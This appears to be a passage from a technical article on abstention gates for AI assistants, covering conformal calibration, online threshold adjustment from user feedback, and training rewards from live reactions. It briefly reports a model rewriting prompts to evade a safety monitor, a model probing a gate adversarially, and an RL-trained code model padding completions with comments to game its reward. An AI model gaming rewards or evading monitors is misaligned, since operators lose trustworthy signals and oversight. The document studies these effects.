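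More importantly, future questions must resemble the calibration questions, and the model must stay the same. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that only chance decides which cases are in the calibration set and which arrive later. Dong and Shinnou's tests split one question set randomly in half, which guarantees exchangeability, so they could not show what happens when it fails. Salem and colleagues tested one such failure by calibrating a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt and then switching to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Selective risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

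A new checkpoint is at least as large a change as a new prompt, so the shop would have to grade new answers and recalibrate after every update. The guarantee also covers only what the grader checked. On TriviaQA, a program marked an answer right if it was similar enough to the reference answer.

### When the average hides a group

Suppose the shop's assistant shows 900 answers about returns, of which 4% are wrong, and 100 about warranties, of which 40% are wrong. Overall, 7.6% are wrong, which meets a 10% limit even though customers with warranty questions get bad advice 40% of the time. If warranty questions become common enough, the overall error rate will also exceed 10%.

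Salem and colleagues deliberately produced this failure. They calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on sets in which half the questions were hard. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, and using separate thresholds for the three levels reduced this to zero. The test somewhat favored this result because it defined difficulty by Qwen3-4B's own uncertainty. When another model's scores defined difficulty instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials and the separate ones in 2%.

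Separate thresholds need enough data in every group. If a group's threshold lets through 28 calibration answers, all correct, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate at 5% allowed failure is still above 10%, so the threshold can't be certified. With 29 correct answers, the bound falls just below 10% and the threshold can be certified. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, 25 graded answers from a new question set were too few to certify any threshold, while 50 gave a coverage of 28% and 500 gave 70%.

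To cope with small groups, Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups below. The method first checks an answer against the threshold of its narrowest group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the answer doesn't meet it, the method tries the next broader group. It calibrates each broader threshold only on answers left over from the narrower groups, since those tend to be harder, and it divides the failure allowance among all the groups. It had no violations in 500 trials with Qwen3-4B on the science questions, but coverage fell from 85% with a single threshold to 48%. On a harder test with ten options per question, the models answered almost no questions. The shop would also have to name its groups in advance, and any group it left out would get no protection.

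### Removing single claims from a long answer

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, deletes those below a threshold and joins the rest into a new answer. This avoids withholding a whole paragraph because one sentence is doubtful.

A method called conformal prediction sets the threshold. For each calibration question, it finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% error allowance, it sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so there is at least a 90% chance that the filtered answer will contain no false claims. The method raised the share of fully correct GPT-4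 biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

An empty answer counts as correct under this definition. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that receive reference documents with each question, and found that strict settings often produced empty or vacuous answers. The guarantee also failed when the questions changed or distracting material was present. Small models that check whether a document supports a claim did as well as or better than large language models asked to rate it, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

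Filtering can also delete the part the customer needed. The assistant might tell her that she can return the headphones within thirty days, that she needs the receipt and that refunds take a week. If the first claim is the most doubtful, filtering can remove the answer to her question. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites doubtful claims in vaguer terms instead of removing them, so she might read that opened headphones can be returned for a limited time. In a mathematical argument, deleting one step can leave later steps unsupported, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. As with whole answers, a guarantee that holds on average can fail for some groups, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) extends the guarantee to separate groups.

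### A separate gate or a model trained to abstain

Developers can also train the policy itself to output "I don't know". One method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Models trained this way give fewer wrong answers, but the improvement may not come from better decisions about when to abstain.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a gate withholds 300 answers, of which 240 are wrong. That leaves 160 errors in 700 answers, a selective risk of 22.9%. If training corrects 35 more answers than it spoils, and the trained model is no better than the gate at choosing which questions to decline, 125 errors remain and the risk is 17.9%. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of accounting to compare TruthRL with gates on the untrained starting model, setting each gate to show as many answers as TruthRL did. Across three models and three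 question sets, about 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the starting model had got wrong. For a gate based on semantic entropy, the figure was 85%. TruthRL still had the lower risk, 26.9% against 31.3%, because its answers were better.

The next test used models trained only to answer correctly, with a gate added afterward. With a probe as the confidence score, this combination had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, and the combination was slightly worse on average on the other two. This suggests that a gate on a well-trained model roughly matches trained abstention. The gate is more practical to adjust, because the developer can move its threshold at any time. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less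 than five points in eight of nine settings.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give one reason such training is hard to steer. The algorithm samples several responses to a question and rewards each one relative to the others. If every response is an answer rather than an abstention, a larger penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out, so the model learns nothing from it. Their own reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results. A separately trained selector, which judges the finished answers of an unchanged Qwen3-14B, did better. Compared with the model's own calibrated self-checking score, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. It also beat the self-checking score on a second question set, NQ-Open, but did worse there than never answering,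 because the researchers had calibrated it only on TriviaQA.

Trained abstention can also be brittle. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds. At a 75% threshold, it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. However, Moon cites earlier work in which models trained for one penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high, so a developer whose penalty for wrong answers is high and stable may still prefer training.

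### Where a withheld answer goes

The cost rule gave silence a value of zero, which is rarely accurate. If the alternative to answering is worth v points, the threshold becomes (c + v) / (1 + c). Suppose c is still 3. A customer who gets no reply may shop elsewhere, and if that makes silence worth −0.5 points, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. If a human employee can answer instead, and the reply is worth 0.6 points after wages, the threshold rises to 90%. The shop therefore needs to know what will happen to withheld answers before it settles on a threshold.

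Showing nothing works well in a code editor, where the programmer keeps typing without knowing that a suggestion was withheld, but it works badly in a support chat, where the customer is waiting for an answer.

A warning label lets the customer see the answer and judge it for herself, but it helps only if she heeds the warning. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A banner disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI made no significant difference to how they saw it. Banners that warned of flattery made it seem less objective but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. These warnings concerned flattery and stayed on screen throughout, so a label on one doubtful fact might work better. Still, *Not All Uncertainty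 Is Equal* (2026) found that people treated displayed uncertainty as a rough cue. Some complained that they couldn't tell how the system had calculated it, and some trusted the answers regardless.

Labels probably become less effective with repetition. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer, and may even take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty. Showing sources instead has mixed effects. According to the experiments summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. On this evidence, the shop should label only the answers its gate has flagged, and should count those answers as shown when it measures selective risk.

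A clarifying question helps when the uncertainty comes from the request. If the sampled answers disagree because the customer didn't say when she bought the headphones, asking for the date may resolve the disagreement. If they disagree because the model lacks information about the returns policy, the question only delays a bad answer. An entropy score doesn't distinguish these cases, so the gate needs another way to do so.

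Passing the request to a stronger model takes more computation but no staff time. Yang and colleagues trained small models to decide which mathematics problems to hand to a much larger model. Qwen3-4B alone solved 69% of the problems and the larger model alone solved 86%. Together they solved 80%, compared with 72% when the same number of problems was handed over at random. For Qwen3-1.7B, handing problems over raised the share solved from 60% to 73%. However, a larger model can't take into account that the shop changed its returns policy last week unless someone gives it the new policy.

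Human review can fix that kind of error, but it is expensive. If the system produces 10,000 outputs a day, the gate withholds 12% of them and each takes three minutes to check, the reviews take 60 hours a day, or about ten people working six hours each. Stricter guarantees quickly increase that workload. If the shop's coverage fell as Qwen3-4B's did with group-by-group thresholds, from 85% to 48%, daily review time would rise from 75 hours to 260. Overloaded reviewers may start approving drafts without reading them closely, which would let uncertain answers reach customers without a proper check. A shop with fewer reviewers could reserve them for cases that risk the most serious mistakes, such as refusing a refund that the customer is owed, and send the other withheld requests to a stronger model.

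## Adjusting the gate from live feedback

A threshold that the shop certified in March can be wrong by May, even if nobody has changed it. A sale may bring in customers who ask about discounts instead of returns, a new product may raise questions unlike any in the calibration set, and a new checkpoint may give the same answers higher confidence scores. Each of these would change how often an answer with a score of 0.75 is correct. The shop could grade new answers and recalibrate, but this takes staff time, and the new threshold would immediately start to go out of date. It could instead adjust the threshold slightly after each answer, based on the reactions to that answer.

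### Adaptive conformal inference

The simplest rule of this kind comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They wrote it for prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to include the right one. The assistant might reply "fourteen or thirty days", for example, instead of choosing. Suppose the shop wants at most 10% of its sets to miss the right answer. Ordinary conformal prediction picks a cut-off that would have let in 90% of the right answers in past data, and keeps it. The adaptive method changes the 10% setting after every round:

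α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the setting in round t, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ was 0.005 in the experiments. A miss therefore lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which slightly narrows the next set.

| Round | Setting | Result | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|
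| 1 | 0.1000 | hit | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | miss | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | miss | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | hit | 0.0920 |

After these four rounds, the cut-off has to let in 90.8% of past right answers instead of 90%. It takes nine hits to offset one miss, so that percentage holds steady only when one round in ten is a miss.

The rule needs no assumption about what caused the shift, because the setting can't run away. If it falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the setting falls. The steps up and down must therefore nearly cancel, which keeps the long-run miss rate close to the target. After T rounds the gap between them is at most

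(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT),

which is 181/T for the numbers above. That allows a gap of 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger γ reacts faster, but the sets then swing between too wide and too narrow. With a very small γ, the method behaves much like a fixed setting.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a target of 90% hits. The method they compared it with kept the setting at 10% but recalculated its cut-off every day from the last 1,250 trading days. Its hit rate still strayed far from 90% for long periods, and it failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Their main chart shows only four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed setting clearly failed on them, so such failures are less common than the chart suggests. The adaptive method did well on all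 12. For the shop, this suggests that recalibrating often won't help much if most of the calibration data is old.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for data that doesn't shift, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, because it holds only on average over the whole stream, so misses could still cluster in a single week.

A gate can use the same steps. With a 10% limit on selective risk, it might raise its threshold by 0.009 after showing a wrong answer and lower it by 0.001 after showing a right one. But Gibbs and Candès's method receives the right answer after every round, while a gate gets no feedback on an answer it withholds. If a run of errors pushes the threshold above every score the model produces, the gate shows nothing and receives no ratings, so the threshold never comes down, even after the developer has fixed the model. The shop could reopen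 the gate by lowering the threshold slightly each time it withholds an answer, treating the withheld answer as a right one. The rule would then limit wrong answers to 10% of all requests, which would permit a selective risk of 20% if the gate showed half of its answers.

### Missing labels and random audits

Users rate only the answers they see, so the logs contain no evidence about whether the withheld answers were right. Suppose two gates each show 800 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and withhold 200. If one gate withheld 200 wrong answers and the other withheld 200 correct ones, their ratings would look the same, even though the second gate caught no errors. The missing ratings can also make a strict threshold look better than it is, because users complain about the errors they see but not about good answers that were withheld.

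The remedy is to check a random sample of withheld answers. Suppose the gate withheld 2,000 answers last month, and an employee reviews 100 of them at random and finds 40 correct. The best estimate is that the gate withheld 40% of them, or 800 answers, needlessly. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 percentage points, so the true number is probably between 600 and 1,000. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews. The sample has to be random. If the employee reviewed only the requests that customers followed up on, the result would describe those customers.

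With a threshold of 75%, the gate withholds answers that have up to a 75% chance of being right. Many of them will be right, so a figure of 40% doesn't by itself show that the threshold is too high. Answers that score just below the threshold are more useful evidence. If the employee reviews another 100 answers with scores between 0.70 and 0.75 and finds 90 correct, the shop is withholding answers that it should show, and it can lower the threshold. If the shop already passes withheld questions to staff, it can get these labels with little extra work by comparing each employee's reply with the answer the gate withheld.

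Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, turned random auditing into a full method for prediction sets. They assume nobody ever checks the sets the system shows. In each round, the method either shows a set or, with a small fixed probability, collects the correct answer instead. Each correct answer reveals how every possible threshold would have done in that round. If the method does this in 5% of rounds, it counts each result 20 times to stand in for the unchecked rounds, and then favours the thresholds with the best estimated record.

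They tested this on a safety monitor that sorts users' prompts into 14 classes, one safe and 13 risky. Rewriting the prompts to evade the monitor cut its accuracy from 79% to 59%. The method used about 5% of the labels, yet its trade-off between hit rate and set size was only somewhat worse than that of adaptive conformal inference, which received every label. But with 8,584 prompts and 32 thresholds, the guarantee allows the expected hit rate to fall up to 23 percentage points below the chosen level. With a million prompts, the maximum shortfall shrinks to about five points, and the method needs labels for only 1% of the prompts. The proof also assumes that the system's actions don't affect later prompts, but real users may well change their prompts in response.

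Developers can also use audits to track selective risk while the data shift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) obtains labels for a sample of recent requests and uses them to compute an upper bound on selective risk. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it.

No method can entirely avoid both errors and needless abstentions. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, studies a simplified problem in which each request comes either from one fixed, unknown source or from an adversary, and the system may decline the adversary's requests without penalty. Earlier work cited there showed that, even for some very simple tasks, any system that starts without knowledge of the source must make on the order of √T errors or √T needless abstentions in T requests, or about 1,000 in a million. Montasser measures how many more errors the system makes than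 the best fixed rule from a given class would make on the requests the system answered. For many classes, both these excess errors and the needless abstentions can be made to grow more slowly than the number of requests, even if the system never gets labels for the requests it declines. Without those labels, the upper bound on needless abstentions has a larger secondary term, which becomes unimportant in the very long run but could still exceed the main term at a million requests.

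### ExAUL: choosing among a thousand thresholds

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a method called ExAUL for the feedback a chatbot actually gets: a thumbs up or down on the answers it shows, and nothing on the rest. They treat the choice of threshold as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result of only the chosen one. The options are 1,000 thresholds spaced evenly from 0 to 1, each with a weight. For every request, the method does the following:

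1. Draw a threshold at random, favouring those with more weight.
2. Show the model's answer if its confidence is at or above that threshold, and withhold it otherwise.
3. Collect the user's rating if the answer was shown.
4. Compute a loss, and reduce the weight of thresholds that would have incurred it.

Drawing the threshold at random helps keep the gate from closing permanently, because an occasional low threshold lets an answer through.

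The loss is (a + λd) / (1 + λ), where a is 1 for a withheld answer and 0 for a shown one. The value of d is 1 for a wrong answer shown, 0 for a right answer shown, and α, the target error rate, for a withheld answer. The constant λ sets how much errors count relative to withheld answers, and Lee and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of requests. With 10,000 requests and a 10% target error rate, λ is 100, and the loss is 0 for a right answer shown, 0.99 for a wrong answer shown and about 0.11 for a withheld answer.

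With these numbers, showing an answer has a lower expected loss than withholding it only if its chance of being wrong is below 11%. The threshold that minimizes this loss will therefore withhold an answer with a 15% chance of error even when the average error rate is well under 10%. In this respect, ExAUL is stricter than its stated goal, which concerns only the average error rate.

A plain bandit method would learn about one threshold per request, which is slow with 1,000 of them. ExAUL learns about many at once. Suppose an answer has a confidence of 0.82, the method draws a threshold of 0.75, and the customer marks the answer wrong. Every threshold up to 0.82 would have shown her the same answer, so the same loss applies to all 820. If the method had drawn 0.90, it would have withheld the answer, as would every other threshold above 0.82. The loss for withholding an answer doesn't depend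 on whether the answer was right, so the method can update those 180 thresholds without a rating, but it learns nothing about the 820 lower ones in that round. To make up for such gaps, it divides each loss by roughly the probability of observing it. If the lower thresholds hold 40% of the total weight, a loss of 0.99 counts as about 2.5.

The guarantee concerns excess errors, V, which is the number of wrong answers shown minus α times the number of answers shown. If V is zero or less, the selective risk is within the target. For T requests and H thresholds, with probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out some very small terms,

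V / T ≤ 4√(ln H / T) + ln(2/δ) / √(T ln H) + 1 / √T.

The excess errors per request shrink towards zero as requests accumulate, whatever order the questions come in and even if users choose them in response to the gate's past decisions. Dividing the right-hand side by coverage and adding α gives a limit on selective risk, so the limit is weak when the gate shows few answers.

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL in a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions. GPT-5.4-mini played a user asking about passages of text and rated GPT-5.4's answers. The confidence score was the agreement among five sampled answers. With a target of 10%, the error rate among shown answers fell steadily to about 11%, while it stayed around 19% without a gate. The theorem's guarantee is weak at this scale. For 15,000 requests and a 5% chance of failure, it allows the error rate to exceed the target by almost 11 percentage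 points, so showing every answer, at an error rate of 19%, would also have satisfied it. At a million requests, the allowance is about 1.3 points.

ExAUL also stayed within its limit, set at 0.20, in a harder test in which GPT-5.4-mini tried to defeat the gate. GPT-5.4-mini first asked only difficult questions, which made the gate withhold more answers. It then mixed in questions that the answering model got wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

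The results were worse when difficult questions dominated. Lee and colleagues mixed TriviaQA with Natural Questions, a harder set drawn from real web searches, in streams of 60,000 questions with a target of 0.10. The table lists the error rate among shown answers.

| Share of harder questions | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| 40% | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| 60% | 0.105 | 0.108 |
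| 80% | 0.138 | 0.130 |

The rate of 0.138 doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows an excess of about five points per request at this length. The rows differ mostly in their mix of easy and hard questions. The error rate was always about 0.16 to 0.21 on the harder set and 0.05 to 0.07 on the easier one. When easy questions were common, they pulled the average under the target, but people asking hard questions still got wrong answers about twice as often as the target allows. The guarantee applies only to the stream as a whole, not to any group within it. A shop that wanted to protect customers with warranty questions would have to run a separate gate for them, which would learn more slowly because it would receive fewer ratings.

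The confidence score caused part of the difficulty. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers tied at the maximum score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, however good the feedback, so a target below 14.8% drives ExAUL towards withholding everything. The few answers it shows along the way may have a high error rate, but they are too few for V to grow much.

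### When the ratings are wrong

The guarantee assumes that each rating is correct. If a customer gives a thumbs up to a polite but wrong answer, ExAUL counts that answer as right. The method also needs a rating for every answer it shows, but most customers of a real shop would give none.

Lee and colleagues flipped some of the ratings to see how much errors of this kind matter. On Natural Questions, with a target of 0.20, flipping up to 10% of the ratings left the true error rate at most 0.008 above the target. Flipping 20% raised it to as much as 0.229. The "true" labels were a model's judgements, which agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time in a separate check.

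Random mistakes in customers' feedback usually raise the reported error rate, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. Suppose the shop shows 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and customers misjudge 10% of each kind. They report 90 right answers as wrong and only 10 wrong answers as right, so the reported error rate is 18% when the true rate is 10%. With this share of misjudgments, a true error rate of e produces a reported rate of 0.1 + 0.8e. A gate set to a target reported rate of 10% could reach it only if every answer shown were right, so it would withhold more and more good answers.

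Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse how false feedback affects prediction sets. Their bound on the gap between the miss rate and its target includes the difference between the number of false "wrong" reports and false "right" reports, divided by the number of rounds. In their image classification test, randomly flipping reports made the standard method's sets larger than necessary, and more flips made them larger still. One of their two repairs ignores a report when the threshold alone determines whether the set contains the right answer. For example, if the set contains every possible answer, a report that it missed must be false. The other repair adds a mechanism to compensate for false reports, so its success depends on how well that mechanism works. In this test, both repairs brought the hit rate back to the target with smaller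 sets.

The shop may face the opposite imbalance. A customer who reads that she has thirty days can't tell that the period is now fourteen, so she may well approve of the wrong answer. If most errors go unnoticed, the reported error rate will be too low and the gate will loosen. An audit should include some of the answers the gate showed, as well as those it withheld. That would also help against deliberately false ratings, since the reviewers don't depend on users' honesty.

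### Code editors that learned when to stay silent

Cursor Tab, the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, puts the decision to stay silent inside the policy. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

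0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is at least that high. This is the cost rule again, with the penalty for a rejected suggestion set at a third of the reward for an accepted one. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the option of jumping to other places in the code.

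Cursor has far more feedback than a shop would. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and almost every suggestion gets a reaction, since a programmer who keeps typing has rejected it. Training, with an update every 1.5 to 2 hours, produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming the number of requests stayed the same. So either users would have rejected nearly all the dropped suggestions, or the new model made up for losing good ones with better suggestions elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues don't separate these effects. The model always earns 0 for staying silent, so training never shows whether users would have accepted a suggestion it withheld.

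The filter reported for GitHub Copilot in 2022, which had a 15% cut-off, made this decision outside the policy. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the characters just before the cursor. The developer can change the cut-off of such a filter without retraining anything. To move Cursor's rule from 25% to 40%, the company would have to change the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4 and retrain the model. Cursor's model, however, can use everything it has computed about the code when it decides whether to show a suggestion, and it can learn to write better suggestions at the same time.

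Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, built a more elaborate, two-stage filter from the Copilot logs of 535 programmers at Microsoft. The first stage uses only the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, and can block a suggestion before Copilot generates it, which saves computation. The second also uses the suggestion itself. On past data, the filter could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions shown, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those.

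Programmers accepted 22.5% of all suggestions in this test. The filter would have hidden about 25% of suggestions, including about 6% of the accepted ones, and raised the acceptance rate to about 28%. In relative terms, that is a quarter fewer suggestions and an acceptance rate about a quarter higher, which is close to Cursor's result. A stricter setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which programmers had rejected. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, and warn that the figure is probably too high. The figure is too high because they subtract the lost acceptances from the wrong total. Counting the lost acceptances directly gives about 38%.

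This test avoided the missing-label problem because Copilot had already shown every suggestion in it. Once such a filter is in use, the suggestions it hides produce no labels, so a later version trained on the new logs would be trained only on suggestions the earlier one had shown. GitHub put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets programmers see a hidden suggestion. This would recover some of the missing labels, but not a random sample of them.

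Both products learn from acceptance, which depends on more than the quality of the code. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues could predict acceptance with 62% accuracy from the logs alone, and with 84% accuracy when they also knew what the programmer was doing at the time, such as thinking or checking documentation. They also found that a model trained to predict acceptance often scored fragments above complete solutions. They tested it on correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible point. When the prompt already included some of the code, the highest-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. A gate that maximised acceptance could therefore show programmers code one word at a time, which may be why Cursor's real reward accounts for a suggestion's size.

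## Turning live user behaviour into a reward

Programmers accept some suggestions because they are short, and customers approve of some wrong answers because they sound right. A gate that learns from these reactions will show such wrong answers for a while, but the operator can correct this by moving the threshold. If the policy learns from these reactions, the answers themselves change. A developer who trains on live feedback therefore has to decide which reactions to count and how to score each one.

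### Choosing what to count

A signal has to be frequent enough to train on and clear enough to interpret. It should also rise only when the product does its users lasting good, which is the hardest condition to check.

User ratings are fairly clear but rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers pressed a thumbs button on about 0.6% of turns. The researchers then used a language model to label the tone of the developers' follow-up messages, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns. In a sample, these labels matched human judgement three times in four. At first, the model often mislabelled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text.

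Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, perhaps because a complaint is more likely than praise to get the user a better answer. The tone of messages was only weakly linked to lasting benefit. Developers whose messages were more positive in one four-week period were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next (correlation 0.15).

Code completion has a much more frequent signal, because programmers accept or ignore nearly every suggestion. GitHub originally tuned Copilot to maximise acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, much as Mozannar and colleagues' acceptance model favoured fragments. Suppose programmers accept 60% of five-character suggestions and 25% of eighty-character ones. The short suggestions have the higher acceptance rate, but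 they save an average of three characters of typing per suggestion, compared with twenty for the long ones.

GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. Its new model raised that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its completions with comments until GitHub penalised the padding. A developer has reason to track both measures, because rewarding acceptances alone favours suggestions that are too short and rewarding length favours ones that are too long.

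### Who responds, to what, and when

Even a clear signal comes from an unrepresentative group of users. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings were 34% positive when its true quality was about 83%. Both figures can be right if dissatisfied users rate about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. For example, if 830 of 1,000 conversations are good, and users rate 1% of the good ones and 9.5% of the bad ones, the log will contain about 8 thumbs up and 16 thumbs down. But the 83% is an estimate from an earlier description of the same correction method, not a count of checked answers.

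Response rates also vary by topic. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 1,000 conversations about refunds, half of them well, and 9,000 about opening hours, 95% of them well. If 10% of the refund customers leave a rating but only 1% of those asking about opening hours do, about 71% of the ratings will be positive, although 90.5% of the conversations went well. The usual remedy is post-stratification, which means averaging the ratings within each topic and weighting each average by the topic's share of all conversations. In this example, that gives the correct figure of 90.5%.

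Correcting for different response rates between topics doesn't work if dissatisfied customers are also likelier than satisfied ones to leave a rating within the same topic. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated both biases on a public set of model answers, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with no outside information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points, because the same ratings fit many combinations of quality and response rate. Adding rough prior knowledge of how often each kind of user responds cut the error to between 4 and 13 points.

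Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can learn this from the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down. But those counts depend on how good the answers are as well as on who rates them. The shop's random audits would be a better source, as long as they included conversations that nobody rated.

The timing of a reaction matters too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or a reply within ten minutes, and found several biases. Users often ignored an early clarifying question and rewarded the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs predictors favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.

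Two more biases came from the surrounding conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score well by recognising the topic. The predictors also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier messages. Both biases largely cancel out when training compares two answers to the same message, because the answers share the same topic and earlier mood. But a predictor that gets much of its accuracy from topic and mood may be poor at telling the two answers apart.

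Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used two, which predicted thumbs up and continued conversation, only to help rank candidate answers when choosing examples for the policy to imitate.

### Meta's heart reactions

Another team at Meta did use a live reaction as a direct reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a message. They checked how hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down each related to whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Hearts had the strongest positive link, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as how many prompts a user had sent on the first day. This is only a correlation. People who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back,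 in which case getting them to leave more hearts wouldn't make them stay.

Users left a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. A model trained on data in that proportion could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contained the user's latest message, up to ten earlier turns, the chatbot's reply and a label for heart or no heart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on this set to estimate the probability of a heart. A missing heart is weak evidence of a bad reply, since almost all good replies received no heart either.

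On later conversations, the reward model's AUROC was 0.85, so a reply with a heart outscored one without 85% of the time. This test compared replies from different conversations, and hearts were concentrated in a few areas, such as companionship and personal writing, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising the topic. The researchers also used a public dataset to check whether a model trained on single labelled replies could rank two replies to the same message. That model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs, but the labels came from annotators, so the test didn't include the biases of live users.

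### Correcting for the added hearts

Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% also inflates the model's probabilities. The correction is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999, in real use and 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, in the training set. The training set therefore multiplies the odds by 111, and dividing by 111 reverses this:

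true odds = raw odds / 111.

A raw score of 0.5 means odds of 1. Dividing the odds by 111 gives 1/111, which is a probability of 1/112, or about 0.9%.

| Raw score | Raw odds | Corrected odds | Corrected chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.081 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.892 | 47% |

The correction assumes that the developers picked examples at random from the messages with hearts and from those without, so that only the proportion of each changed. It never changes the order of the scores. Han and colleagues trained the policy by generating four replies to each prompt and selecting among them with the reward, so the highest-scoring reply is the same with or without the correction.

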